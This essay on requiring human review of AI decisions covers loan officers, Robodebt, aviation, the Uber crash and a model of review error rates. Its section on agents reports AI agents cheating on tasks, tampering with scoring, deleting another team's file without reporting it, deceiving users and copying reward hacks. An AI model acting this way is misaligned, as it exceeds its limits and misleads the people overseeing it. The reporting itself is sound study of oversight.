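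Petrov's story provides little evidence about *c*, the chance that a person notices the mistake. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and his decision was partly a guess. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so it is uncertain that he prevented a war. People retell the story because he was right. Three weeks earlier, Soviet officers had ordered a pilot to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Humans made that decision, and humans also made the decision to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 from the USS Vincennes.

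Petrov had independent evidence against the satellite warning, because ground radar had detected no missiles. A pause is much less useful to someone who can see only the machine's output.

### Agents that break the rules

Many AI systems are now agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only producing a score. An agent can get the right result by a forbidden method. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

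Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent had needed approval for each deletion, a person could have asked whose file it was.

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Scenarios that give an agent a chance to cheat also don't measure how often it would cheat in an office. But the problem also occurs outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task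 and used some deception.

Deception makes approval harder, because a reviewer may have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Rejecting a cheat also may not stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% did so after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. A human reviewer would therefore need to reject the cheat and keep other agents from seeing it.

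The worst model in Gray Swan's test cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so a company may gain more by changing its model than by hiring reviewers. The results have little bearing on the bank's scoring software, which produces a number and cannot delete anything. They support requiring human approval for agents that can do damage, for as long as those agents keep misbehaving.

### Losing control one decision at a time

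Handing thousands of decisions to AI might weaken people's control over institutions, though no single decision, such as whether to approve a loan, threatens it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part, and that if AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

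A government that collects most of its revenue from workers has more reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content than one that collects it from companies run by AI. Voters could try to use the state to restrain those companies, but the companies' wealth would also give them influence over the state. Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI, because an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not.

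Staff who make decisions can also object to a cruel policy by complaining about it, leaking it or refusing to apply it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a duty on managers to review it. Both measures depend on staff being close enough to the cases to have something to report.

This forecast is hard to test, and requiring a signature may not help. An officer who has to approve 500 recommendations a day keeps her job but has little influence, and her employer could easily replace her if she objected. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions depend on people, and a legal duty to employ someone at the end of an automated process creates only weak dependence. Their argument supports keeping human control over budgets, policies and the choice of systems more than it supports human approval of every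 loan.

### If the AI is more accurate than people

If the bank's software came to predict default better than any of its officers, the argument from missing facts would fail for most files, because an officer's overrides would usually add errors. The argument would hold only for the kinds of case in which she could show that her overrides were still right more often than wrong. Such cases could exist even if the software were more accurate on average.

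Repeated error would remain a danger even with a more accurate system. A system with a 1% error rate misjudges 10,000 people in a million, and if the errors share a cause, those people may all belong to one group, such as seasonal workers. Someone would still need to compare results across cases to find these errors. The case for pausing before acting weakens as false alarms become rarer, but with nuclear weapons the potential loss is so great that false alarms would have to be extremely rare before the pause stopped being worthwhile.

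The argument from rule-breaking still applies if AI becomes more accurate, because an agent can be very good at a task and still break a rule to complete it. The argument will fail when agents reliably stay within their limits. The argument that people are owed a hearing also still applies, to the extent that it is based on respect for the person and not on a hope of better results, though an appeal might be enough to satisfy it. The concern about human control of institutions grows as AI improves, because each gain in accuracy gives organisations another reason to stop relying on people.

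## The case that the requirement adds errors and delay

Arguments for requiring a human decision often begin with a machine's mistake. Critics of the requirement reply that people also make mistakes, often more than machines do, and that lawmakers rarely compare the two error rates. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, has taken this argument furthest.

### Lobel's comparison of people and machines

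Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, sees strong evidence that AI works well in high-stakes fields such as medicine, transport and finance, yet the higher the stakes, the more lawmakers want a human in the loop. If AI is better at the task, such rules do the most harm where mistakes are most serious. She writes that hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders would restrict AI, and virtually none would require it even where studies have found it safest. More recently, Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, reports that seven American states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or payment.

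Lobel blames a double standard in which policymakers judge a machine's failures in absolute terms without asking how often people fail at the same task. She traces this to people's tendency to prefer what they already have, feel losses more strongly than gains, distrust whatever seems artificial and overrate their own performance. The law professor Andrew Keane Woods had already made a similar charge in *Robophobia* (2022), comparing the mistake to refusing a measles vaccine because of its side effects without considering the danger of measles.

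Lobel wants policymakers to compare the machine with the current human decision-maker on six axes:

- performance on the desired outcome, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- capacity to handle more cases and reach more people
- opacity, or how well anyone can explain the decision
- how easily others can trace and detect failures
- prospects for learning and improvement
- the liability rules that apply when something goes wrong

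If a bank's software can't explain a refusal, that counts against it, but a loan officer may also give a sincere reason that had little to do with her decision. The axes have no weights, however, so they can't settle a case in which the software is more accurate and the officer is easier to question. Lobel's *The Case for Automation Rights* (2024), a shorter piece from three months earlier, also listed the protection of rights and liberties, such as equality and privacy. The later essay leaves this out of its list and argues that lawmakers give privacy too much weight.

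Where AI performs better than people, Lobel proposes a right to demand AI and a duty to use it, which she calls "automation rights". She already argued for a right to an automated decision in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023). An applicant who distrusted the loan officer could insist that the software decide, and in some circumstances the law would forbid the officer to intervene.

Several of her examples support using AI but not removing the person. She cites Amit Haim's finding that algorithmic tools helped caseworkers investigate child abuse and lowered the risk of invasive investigations, but caseworkers still did the investigating. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, gives its score to a judge, who passes the sentence. Her example of clearing old criminal records is better. Once a legislature has decided who qualifies, the state can apply the rule automatically,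 and people no longer lose out because they never filed the paperwork.

### Palmer's oversight of the whole system

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer would keep people in charge but take them out of most individual decisions. Palmer accepts three of the four conditions for a real review (authority, competence and independence) but applies them to the oversight system as a whole. Palmer drops the fourth condition, timing, so a decision can take effect before anyone examines it, provided that people can contest it easily and get it corrected quickly.

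At the bank, this would mean that a team tests the software before release, monitors its results and can halt it or reverse its decisions, instead of an officer signing each refusal. Palmer thinks such measures, which include circuit breakers and checks by a different AI model, control repeated errors better than requiring a person to approve every decision. That is plausible for faults that show up only across many files, but an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses would still have to wait for a correction.

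Palmer makes an exception for "a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual", for which the right control is still a human who can hear the person and change the outcome. This class is close to the one Article 22 of the GDPR covers, so Palmer disagrees less with that law than the red-flag comparison suggests. Palmer mainly objects to the spread of the expectation of a human check from those decisions into procurement standards, company policies and official guidance. But the class may not be small if it includes refused loans, as Article 22 does.

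### The argument in premises

Neither author sets the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The AI is more accurate than the person at this task.
2. The person cannot tell when the AI is wrong.
3. Delay harms people.
4. Therefore the person should not have the final say.

The evidence that mechanical rules are more accurate than experts goes back a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors in the 1920s and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. The rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them,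 the two were roughly level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in less than 6%. Where the two are level, replacing the expert may save time but won't prevent many errors.

Recht argues that the rules beat people almost by definition, because of how researchers compare them. Researchers score each prediction against what actually happened, and the best average score over all the cases wins. Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical in the bank's data, and 80 of them would repay. The best rule approves them all and is right 80 times. An officer who refuses 20 of them on a hunch that carries no extra information can expect to be right only 68 times, 64 among those she approves and 4 among those she refuses. To beat the rule, she has to know something that isn't in the data, like Meehl's broken leg.

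This reasoning applies when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the relevant data, the future resembles the past and only the average result matters. Predicting loan defaults and parole violations fits these conditions reasonably well, but surgery on a condition nobody has seen before does not. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still help if she knows which recommendations to reverse. But suppose the software is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. A reviewer who catches half of its 50 errors and reverses only 3% of its correct answers removes 25 mistakes and adds 28 or 29. The more accurate the software is, the more selective she has to be. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI lowered performance where the AI alone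 did better than people alone, and raised it where the AI did not.

A human reviewer can spot the system's errors when she has independent evidence. Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar, and Australian welfare officers could ask employers for pay records before Robodebt removed that step. A reviewer who sees only what the machine has already processed is less likely to spot its errors. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan give the example of software that corrects colour and noise in photographs. They expect continuous human intervention there to cause more errors than it prevents.

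Delay matters most when someone is in danger or losing money while the reviewer reads. Dinstein and Kim note that a human check would cancel out the benefit of a chatbot that helps people find a form, and that a wrong answer wastes only a moment of the user's time. They would probably keep a person involved in approving reimbursements. Delay can also protect people, as it would have in Robodebt.

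If all three premises hold, they count against having a person approve each case, but a person could still hear appeals or stop the system. The conclusion also assumes that accuracy and speed should decide the matter. Woods allows for other preferences, and would let a patient choose a less effective human surgeon because the patient bears most of the risk. Driving yourself when a safer autonomous car is available is different because it also endangers other people on the road. On that reasoning, the bank could offer a human decision to applicants who want one without imposing it on everyone else.

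### Autopilots and the pilots who watch them

One of Lobel's examples is an aviation rule that already requires automation in place of manual control. Between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, suitably equipped aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, as long as they use an autopilot to hold their altitude. She describes this as a long-established "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule for the riskiest conditions in commercial aviation, and links it to harsh weather.

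The rule exists for other reasons. In 2002, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed applying it across the country to save fuel and time, give controllers more flexibility and fit more aircraft into the sky. The agency's guidance, *AC 91-85B* (2019), says that the autopilot must be engaged in level cruise except when circumstances such as turbulence require the crew to disengage it.

The pilots also check that the two main altimeters agree to within 200 feet, and compare them with a standby instrument about once an hour. If the automatic altitude control fails, they tell air traffic control and normally ask to leave the airspace, while the controller gives them 2,000 feet of separation. The pilots are on the loop, and their separate instruments help them tell when to take over.

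Manufacturers have proposed reducing the crew's role further by letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, June 2025) reports that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, studied the proposal and concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety to a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". EASA did not find that one pilot was more dangerous, but its concerns include fatigue, grogginess on waking, a lone pilot becoming incapacitated and the loss of cross-checks between colleagues. Several of these are human weaknesses, so a critic could answer that a fully automatic aircraft would avoid them, though that aircraft would still have to handle every failure that crews now deal with.

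Woods uses another flight as an example, Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Woods blames the combination of a highly automated aircraft and a human override. But the autopilot had disconnected after ice disrupted the speed readings, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The accident is good evidence that people who mostly watch a machine may fly badly when they suddenly have to take over. It gives little support to the idea that the machine should have kept control, because the autopilot had lost the speed readings it needed.

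The aviation example therefore supports letting a machine alone handle a narrow task with a measurable target, such as holding an altitude, while trained people supervise. The equivalent at the bank would be to stop officers from estimating default risk by instinct, but let them intervene when they find that the software has the wrong income figure.

### Is it a double standard?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the comparison between human and machine decisions on which this case rests, calling the two "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". They argue that machine decisions about people tend to give more weight to whatever can be counted, which changes the decision itself, much as magazine rankings reduce very different law schools to one number. They also argue that machines cannot incorporate emotion, morality or value judgements.

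Solove and Matsumi's reply is limited to decisions about people and largely sets aside uses such as autonomous vehicles, where Lobel's case is strongest. Machines can also take in more information than they used to, and Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records. Solove and Matsumi agree with the critics that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument supports caution about using the software at all more than it supports adding an officer's signature.

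A stronger objection is that a tool's measured accuracy can be misleading. Coston and Kawakami (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that the way developers formulate a problem and the data they use can undermine the case for a predictive tool. Software that predicts reoffending, for example, usually learns from arrests. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a tool that predicts those arrests will look accurate. A bank has a similar problem because it can observe repayment only by the people it lent to. These problems weaken the claim that the tool is better, but they don't show that a human decision-maker is fairer. Lobel argues that algorithmic tools have reduced racial bias in criminal justice overall.

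A system can also do well in testing and worse in use. Software trained on borrowers in a boom may misjudge borrowers in a recession. Lobel and Woods answer that machines improve faster than people, and Woods would consider allowing self-driving cars that are 20% worse than human drivers if wide use would soon make them much better. But each update has to be tested again, and the people hurt in the meantime may not be those who benefit later.

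Comparisons from real use can mislead too. Woods cites Tesla's figure of one accident or similar event per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous system engaged, against one crash per 492,000 miles for American cars in general. Woods concedes that new cars of similar value would be a fairer comparison. The Teslas also had human drivers, so the figures can't show that removing the human would be safer.

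Some decisions have no agreed right answer. In a bail hearing, a fair score might mean one that labels black and white defendants as flight risks at the same rate, one that clears them at the same rate, or one that ignores race. Woods cites work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan on why such definitions of fairness conflict, and accepts that an algorithm is the wrong choice if policymakers don't want to state their goal. But Woods also sees an advantage in having to state it, because a judge who decides case by case can keep it hidden. Even if a legislature openly chose a goal for every defendant, it would still have to decide whether judges should be free to depart from it.

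## The case that human review reassures without protecting

Lobel and Palmer would take people out of most individual decisions, largely because they expect software to do better. A third group of critics doubts the human reviewer just as much but trusts the software far less. If a welfare office has a faulty program and an official who can't spot its faults, removing the official leaves the faulty program making the decisions. These critics want the office to examine the program much more closely, or not use it at all. They also think the official's signature does harm, because it reassures people who would otherwise demand that examination.

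### What governments ask of the reviewer

The main evidence for this position comes from Green's survey of 41 policies on government algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern two disputed kinds of American risk-assessment tool, one used in criminal justice and the other in child protection. The policies take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
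- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's federal directive, for example, says that a human must make the final decision when the likely impact is high.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input, including a Washington State law on facial recognition.

Green thinks all three fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the tools people object to, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. Where the restrictions apply, an agency can avoid them by adding a token reviewer.

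Discretion helps only if people use it well. When police in London tried live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges make the opposite mistake, often overruling a tool's advice to release a defendant.

None of the policies that call for "meaningful" human input defines it precisely, but Green finds that they require much the same authority, understanding and independence as the regulators' lists. Judges already have the authority. Explanations meant to help people understand a tool's advice have, in experiments, led them to trust the advice more even when it was wrong. Seeing a risk score can also undermine independence, because it tends to make people give risk more weight than they otherwise would, often without noticing.

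### How a signature protects a bad tool

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court knew that critics had found errors and bias in such tools, and it required the scores to come with a list of these concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

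Green calls this reasoning circular. A score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, it needs to be good enough to justify that influence. The court could reply that a score may be one factor among several, like a probation officer's opinion. But the judge's discretion still isn't evidence that the score is reliable.

Officials can also describe a tool one way when promoting it and another when defending it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green argues that this lets agencies and vendors take credit when a tool works and blame the staff when it doesn't.

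Green argues that an agency should improve a tool or stop using it if it expects staff to overrule the tool often. He would ban police facial recognition even if it were accurate and the reviewers were excellent, because he objects to the surveillance itself. For other tools, he proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify a tool publicly before adopting it. He accepts decisions that are mostly automated when a trustworthy tool applies a rule that requires little judgment, so his position on routine cases is close to Lobel's.

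These examples show officials using human review as a defence, but they don't show that the officials would otherwise have dropped the tools. There is some evidence that a human presence reassures people. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

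### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers keep adding reviewers partly because a person is easy to identify in a statute. That makes it easy to fall into the MABA-MABA trap of expecting a person to supply whatever the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues describe how a person and a machine can instead do worse together. A slow reviewer can hold up a fast machine, and a fast machine can leave the reviewer no time to think. Handing control from one to the other also creates a chance of error that doesn't exist when either works alone.

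A self-driving car may follow a motorway well but fail to recognise debris on the road. Under the MABA-MABA approach, which gives each task to whichever of human or machine is better at it, the car would hand control to the driver whenever it met debris. The driver, who may have been idle for an hour, would then have to understand the situation and steer within a second or two. American regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash.

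An override can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. In August 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the ship's new navigation system into manual mode because it was prone to errors. He didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but the lettering was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

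The captain had the authority to overrule the machine and a good reason to do it, but he did not clearly understand what would happen when he did. A law that grants reviewers the power to override cannot give them that understanding.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers fall into the trap because they rarely specify the human reviewer's role. The paper lists nine possible roles, and a loan officer would need different things for each.

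| Role | What the officer is there to do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | Evidence of her own and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Early warning and practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons | An understanding of how the software reached its answer |
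| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Real control over it |
| Stand-in | Show that the bank has done something about the risks of automation | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to take her time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software could do | Only to be present |
| Interface | Help the applicant deal with the system | Knowledge of its questions and jargon |

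A law that just requires "human review" lets the bank choose among these roles, and the cheapest ones need the officer only to be present. Nobody can then tell whether the law has worked, because the right test depends on which role lawmakers intended. If they wanted her to correct errors, an inspector should count the errors she corrects. If they wanted her to explain refusals, the inspector should instead ask applicants whether they understood the reasons.

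The roles can also conflict. Keeping a person in a decision out of respect for the applicant may be worthwhile even if it causes more mistakes, but lawmakers should know they are making that choice. Crootof and colleagues suspect that professionals sometimes defend their jobs by claiming to catch errors. If the aim were accuracy, the law could require better software instead.

Naming the role of human reviewer doesn't guarantee that anyone can perform it, and legislators may prefer vague wording because it wins votes from people who want different things. But naming the role at least gives critics a claim they can test.

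### The nearest person takes the blame

Accountability is the part of a human reviewer's role most open to abuse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

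Elish opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Herzberg was crossing a road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit her. An Uber employee sat at the wheel. According to Chiodo and colleagues, she had to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake without touching either, because touching them would switch off the self-driving system. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

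The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so for about four seconds it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before, roughly the time a person takes to react. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Police said the operator had been watching the television programme *The Voice*.

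The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company. Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator was later charged with negligent homicide.

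She bore some responsibility for the crash. Police called it "entirely avoidable", and a driver watching the road might have braked without waiting for an alert. The investigators also publicly criticised Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that the company escaped all legal liability, but the AI governance lawyer Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that it settled with Herzberg's family. The case supports a narrower version of Elish's claim: criminal liability fell on the employee, who had far less say over the car's design than her employer.

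The Uber operator was on the loop, but a wrongful arrest in Detroit is closer to the loan officer's situation, because police had to decide whether to act on a computer's suggestion. They arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the police investigation. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective.

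Caseworkers can be blamed whether they overrule a tool or follow it. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if a tragedy follows their decision to overrule, and for enforcing bias if the tool they follow discriminates.

To decide who should pay for such failures, Htin uses a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a fault in the bank's software wrongly refuses one applicant in 100, and each loses £1,000. The expected loss is £10 a file. If finding the fault would take £15 of the officer's time per file, she is not negligent for missing it. The developer is negligent if it could have fixed the fault for £5,000, or 50p a file across 10,000 files.

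Courts seldom have such clear figures for AI. Htin would therefore presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. An organisation that added a human reviewer without designing the work around human limits would also be negligent.

### Five places where review breaks down

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human review into five groups: faults in the AI, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the reviewer, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Only one group covers the reviewer's own failings, such as fatigue, bias or lack of courage.

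They apply the list to the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, where a person had to confirm the fire before anyone called the fire brigade, though the alarm was not AI. The alarm worked, but the short message it sent to the monitoring office did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty, who was working alone on his third day in the job, telephoned a guard to check. The climb to the attic took six minutes, and the guard went up to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer, instead of the fire brigade. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade.

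The employee hesitated when he should have called for help, but the interface, the workflow and the French practice of not connecting alarms directly to the fire brigade had already delayed the response. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind usually happen because the person is poorly integrated into the system. Their examples can't show that this is the usual cause, because they chose cases that had gone wrong. The list is more useful for checking a system before an accident.

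They also warn courts against making the reviewer a scapegoat, and suggest borrowing an approach from British asbestos cases. Some workers had developed cancer after being exposed to asbestos at several firms, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. The court made each employer pay damages in proportion to how long the worker had been exposed there. A court could similarly divide the blame for a wrongful loan refusal between the developer, the bank and the officer, but it would have trouble setting the shares because there is no obvious equivalent of exposure time.

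Mistakes become harder to trace as the officer gains influence. In the involved interaction that Chiodo and colleagues favour, she and the software each change what the other does next, so it may be impossible to work out who caused a mistake.

### Impossible, or badly resourced?

Defenders of human review can answer that most of these people never had a fair chance. We can learn little about how a trained reviewer with enough time and the authority to act would perform from the failures of a new employee working alone or a driver who gets 0.2 seconds' warning.

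American railway rules show what designing for a human reviewer can involve. Crootof and colleagues describe regulations under which designers of train control systems must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her adequately before she has to act, and give her prompt feedback on what the automation is doing and why. The rules also cover training, the placing of controls and even the number of colours on a display. Companies must write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that someone can check them later. Uber's test car gave its operator too little involvement and too little warning. Such rules are expensive, however, and regulators wrote them for an industry in which failures kill people, so a benefits office is unlikely to get the same attention.

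Green doubts that resources would be enough to make human review effective. Judges have plenty of authority but still overrule tools badly, and automation bias persists after training. He also raises Bainbridge's concern about asking people to check a machine that outperforms them.

But this evidence mostly concerns one remedy at a time, not what happens when reviewers have time, training, authority and independent evidence together. Green himself calls the potential for improvement an open empirical question. He notes that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. He also cites an evaluation of the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. This suggests that review can sometimes work.

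The resource problem looks harder in recent writing on American government, because agencies often adopt AI to save time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) welcomes new rules in states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, but warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment". Spatola, a social psychologist, found that people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and were worse at noticing even obvious errors when those systems later went wrong. A trial in the first month could therefore overstate how well review will work after a year.

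Working conditions add to the effect, because an official with a productivity target loses time whenever she questions the software and may gain nothing by being right. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using the system repeatedly, and making sure they can override it in practice. An agency that followed this advice might lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

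The studies so far give good reason to distrust human review as agencies commonly run it, but much weaker reason to think that it must fail. Green would require agencies that rely on review to prove that it works. A bank could start testing its own review by adding 50 files with known mistakes to an officer's normal work, some months after she started using the software. If she caught only three, the bank could no longer cite her signature as a safeguard.

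## How a human's final say changes the error rate

A bank could measure how often a loan officer catches the software's mistakes by planting known mistakes in her files, but even a high catch rate doesn't prove that her review reduces errors. The bank also needs to know how often she replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one, and how often the software is right without her. It can calculate her effect on the error rate from these three numbers, and experiments give some idea of how large they are.

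### When review breaks even

Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the officer's catch rate *c* and her wrong-override rate *w*. The software gets a share *a* of the files right, and they stay right unless she wrongly overrides them, which leaves *a*(1 − *w*). It gets the other 1 − *a* wrong, and she corrects a share *c* of those. Together these give

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Her review adds (1 − *a*)*c* and takes away *aw*, so it reduces errors only if

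*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the software is correct. Software that is right 95% of the time makes 19 good recommendations for every bad one, so the officer has 19 chances to introduce a mistake for each chance to fix one. She reduces errors only if her catch rate is more than 19 times her wrong-override rate.

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications. Software with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors on its own. An officer with a catch rate of 30% and a wrong-override rate of 3% corrects 150 of them, but she also reverses 285 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, so the bank ends up with 635 errors. If the software were only 80% accurate, the same officer would correct 600 of its 2,000 errors and add 240 new ones, leaving 1,640.

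| AI accuracy | Ratio *c*/*w* needed | Errors by the AI alone | Errors after this officer's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,640 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 970 |
| 95% | 19 | 500 | 635 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 367 |

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of the software's errors (*c*) and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations (*w*), however accurate the software is. She reduces the total number of errors only if the software's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), or about 91%. Software that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. She corrects 30 of them but adds 297, leaving 367.

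Equivalently, review reduces errors if her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones. With the 95% accurate software, only 150 of her 435 overrides are right, so review adds errors. With the 80% accurate software, 600 of her 840 overrides are right, so review reduces errors.

An officer who ignores the software's recommendations and judges every file herself reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the software. If she is less accurate, she can reduce errors only by choosing carefully which recommendations to override.

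The bank would need a large test to find out whether its reviewer lowers or raises the error rate. If the software is 95% accurate and she catches 30% of its errors, she breaks even when she wrongly overrides about 1.6% of its correct decisions. In 100 files that the software judged correctly, that rate would produce one or two wrong overrides, and a rate of 3% would produce three. Chance could easily account for the difference. The bank would need roughly 1,000 such files to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

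The table also assumes that the officer behaves the same way however good the software is, which is unlikely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. An officer who relaxes this way will probably make fewer wrong overrides as well as fewer right ones. If both rates halve, the ratio between them doesn't change, so with the 95% accurate software she would still add errors, about 68 instead of 135.

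### When some mistakes matter more

An error count gives a wrongful refusal and a bad loan equal weight. Let *M* be the harm from an AI error that the officer misses and *K* the harm from a wrong override. In the 95% example, her review prevents 150 AI errors and causes 285 wrong overrides, so it reduces total harm only if *M* is more than 1.9 times *K*. This break-even weight is the ratio she needs divided by the ratio she has, here 19 divided by 10. With 99% accurate software, it rises to 9.9.

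The harms of missed errors and mistaken overrides are easiest to compare when people review only one kind of recommendation, as clinicians review denials of care under California's SB 1120. A clinician who misses a wrong denial leaves a patient without necessary treatment, while one who overrides a correct denial makes the insurer pay for treatment the patient didn't need. Many people would consider the first error at least twice as bad, so they could reasonably want the review even if it increased the total number of errors.

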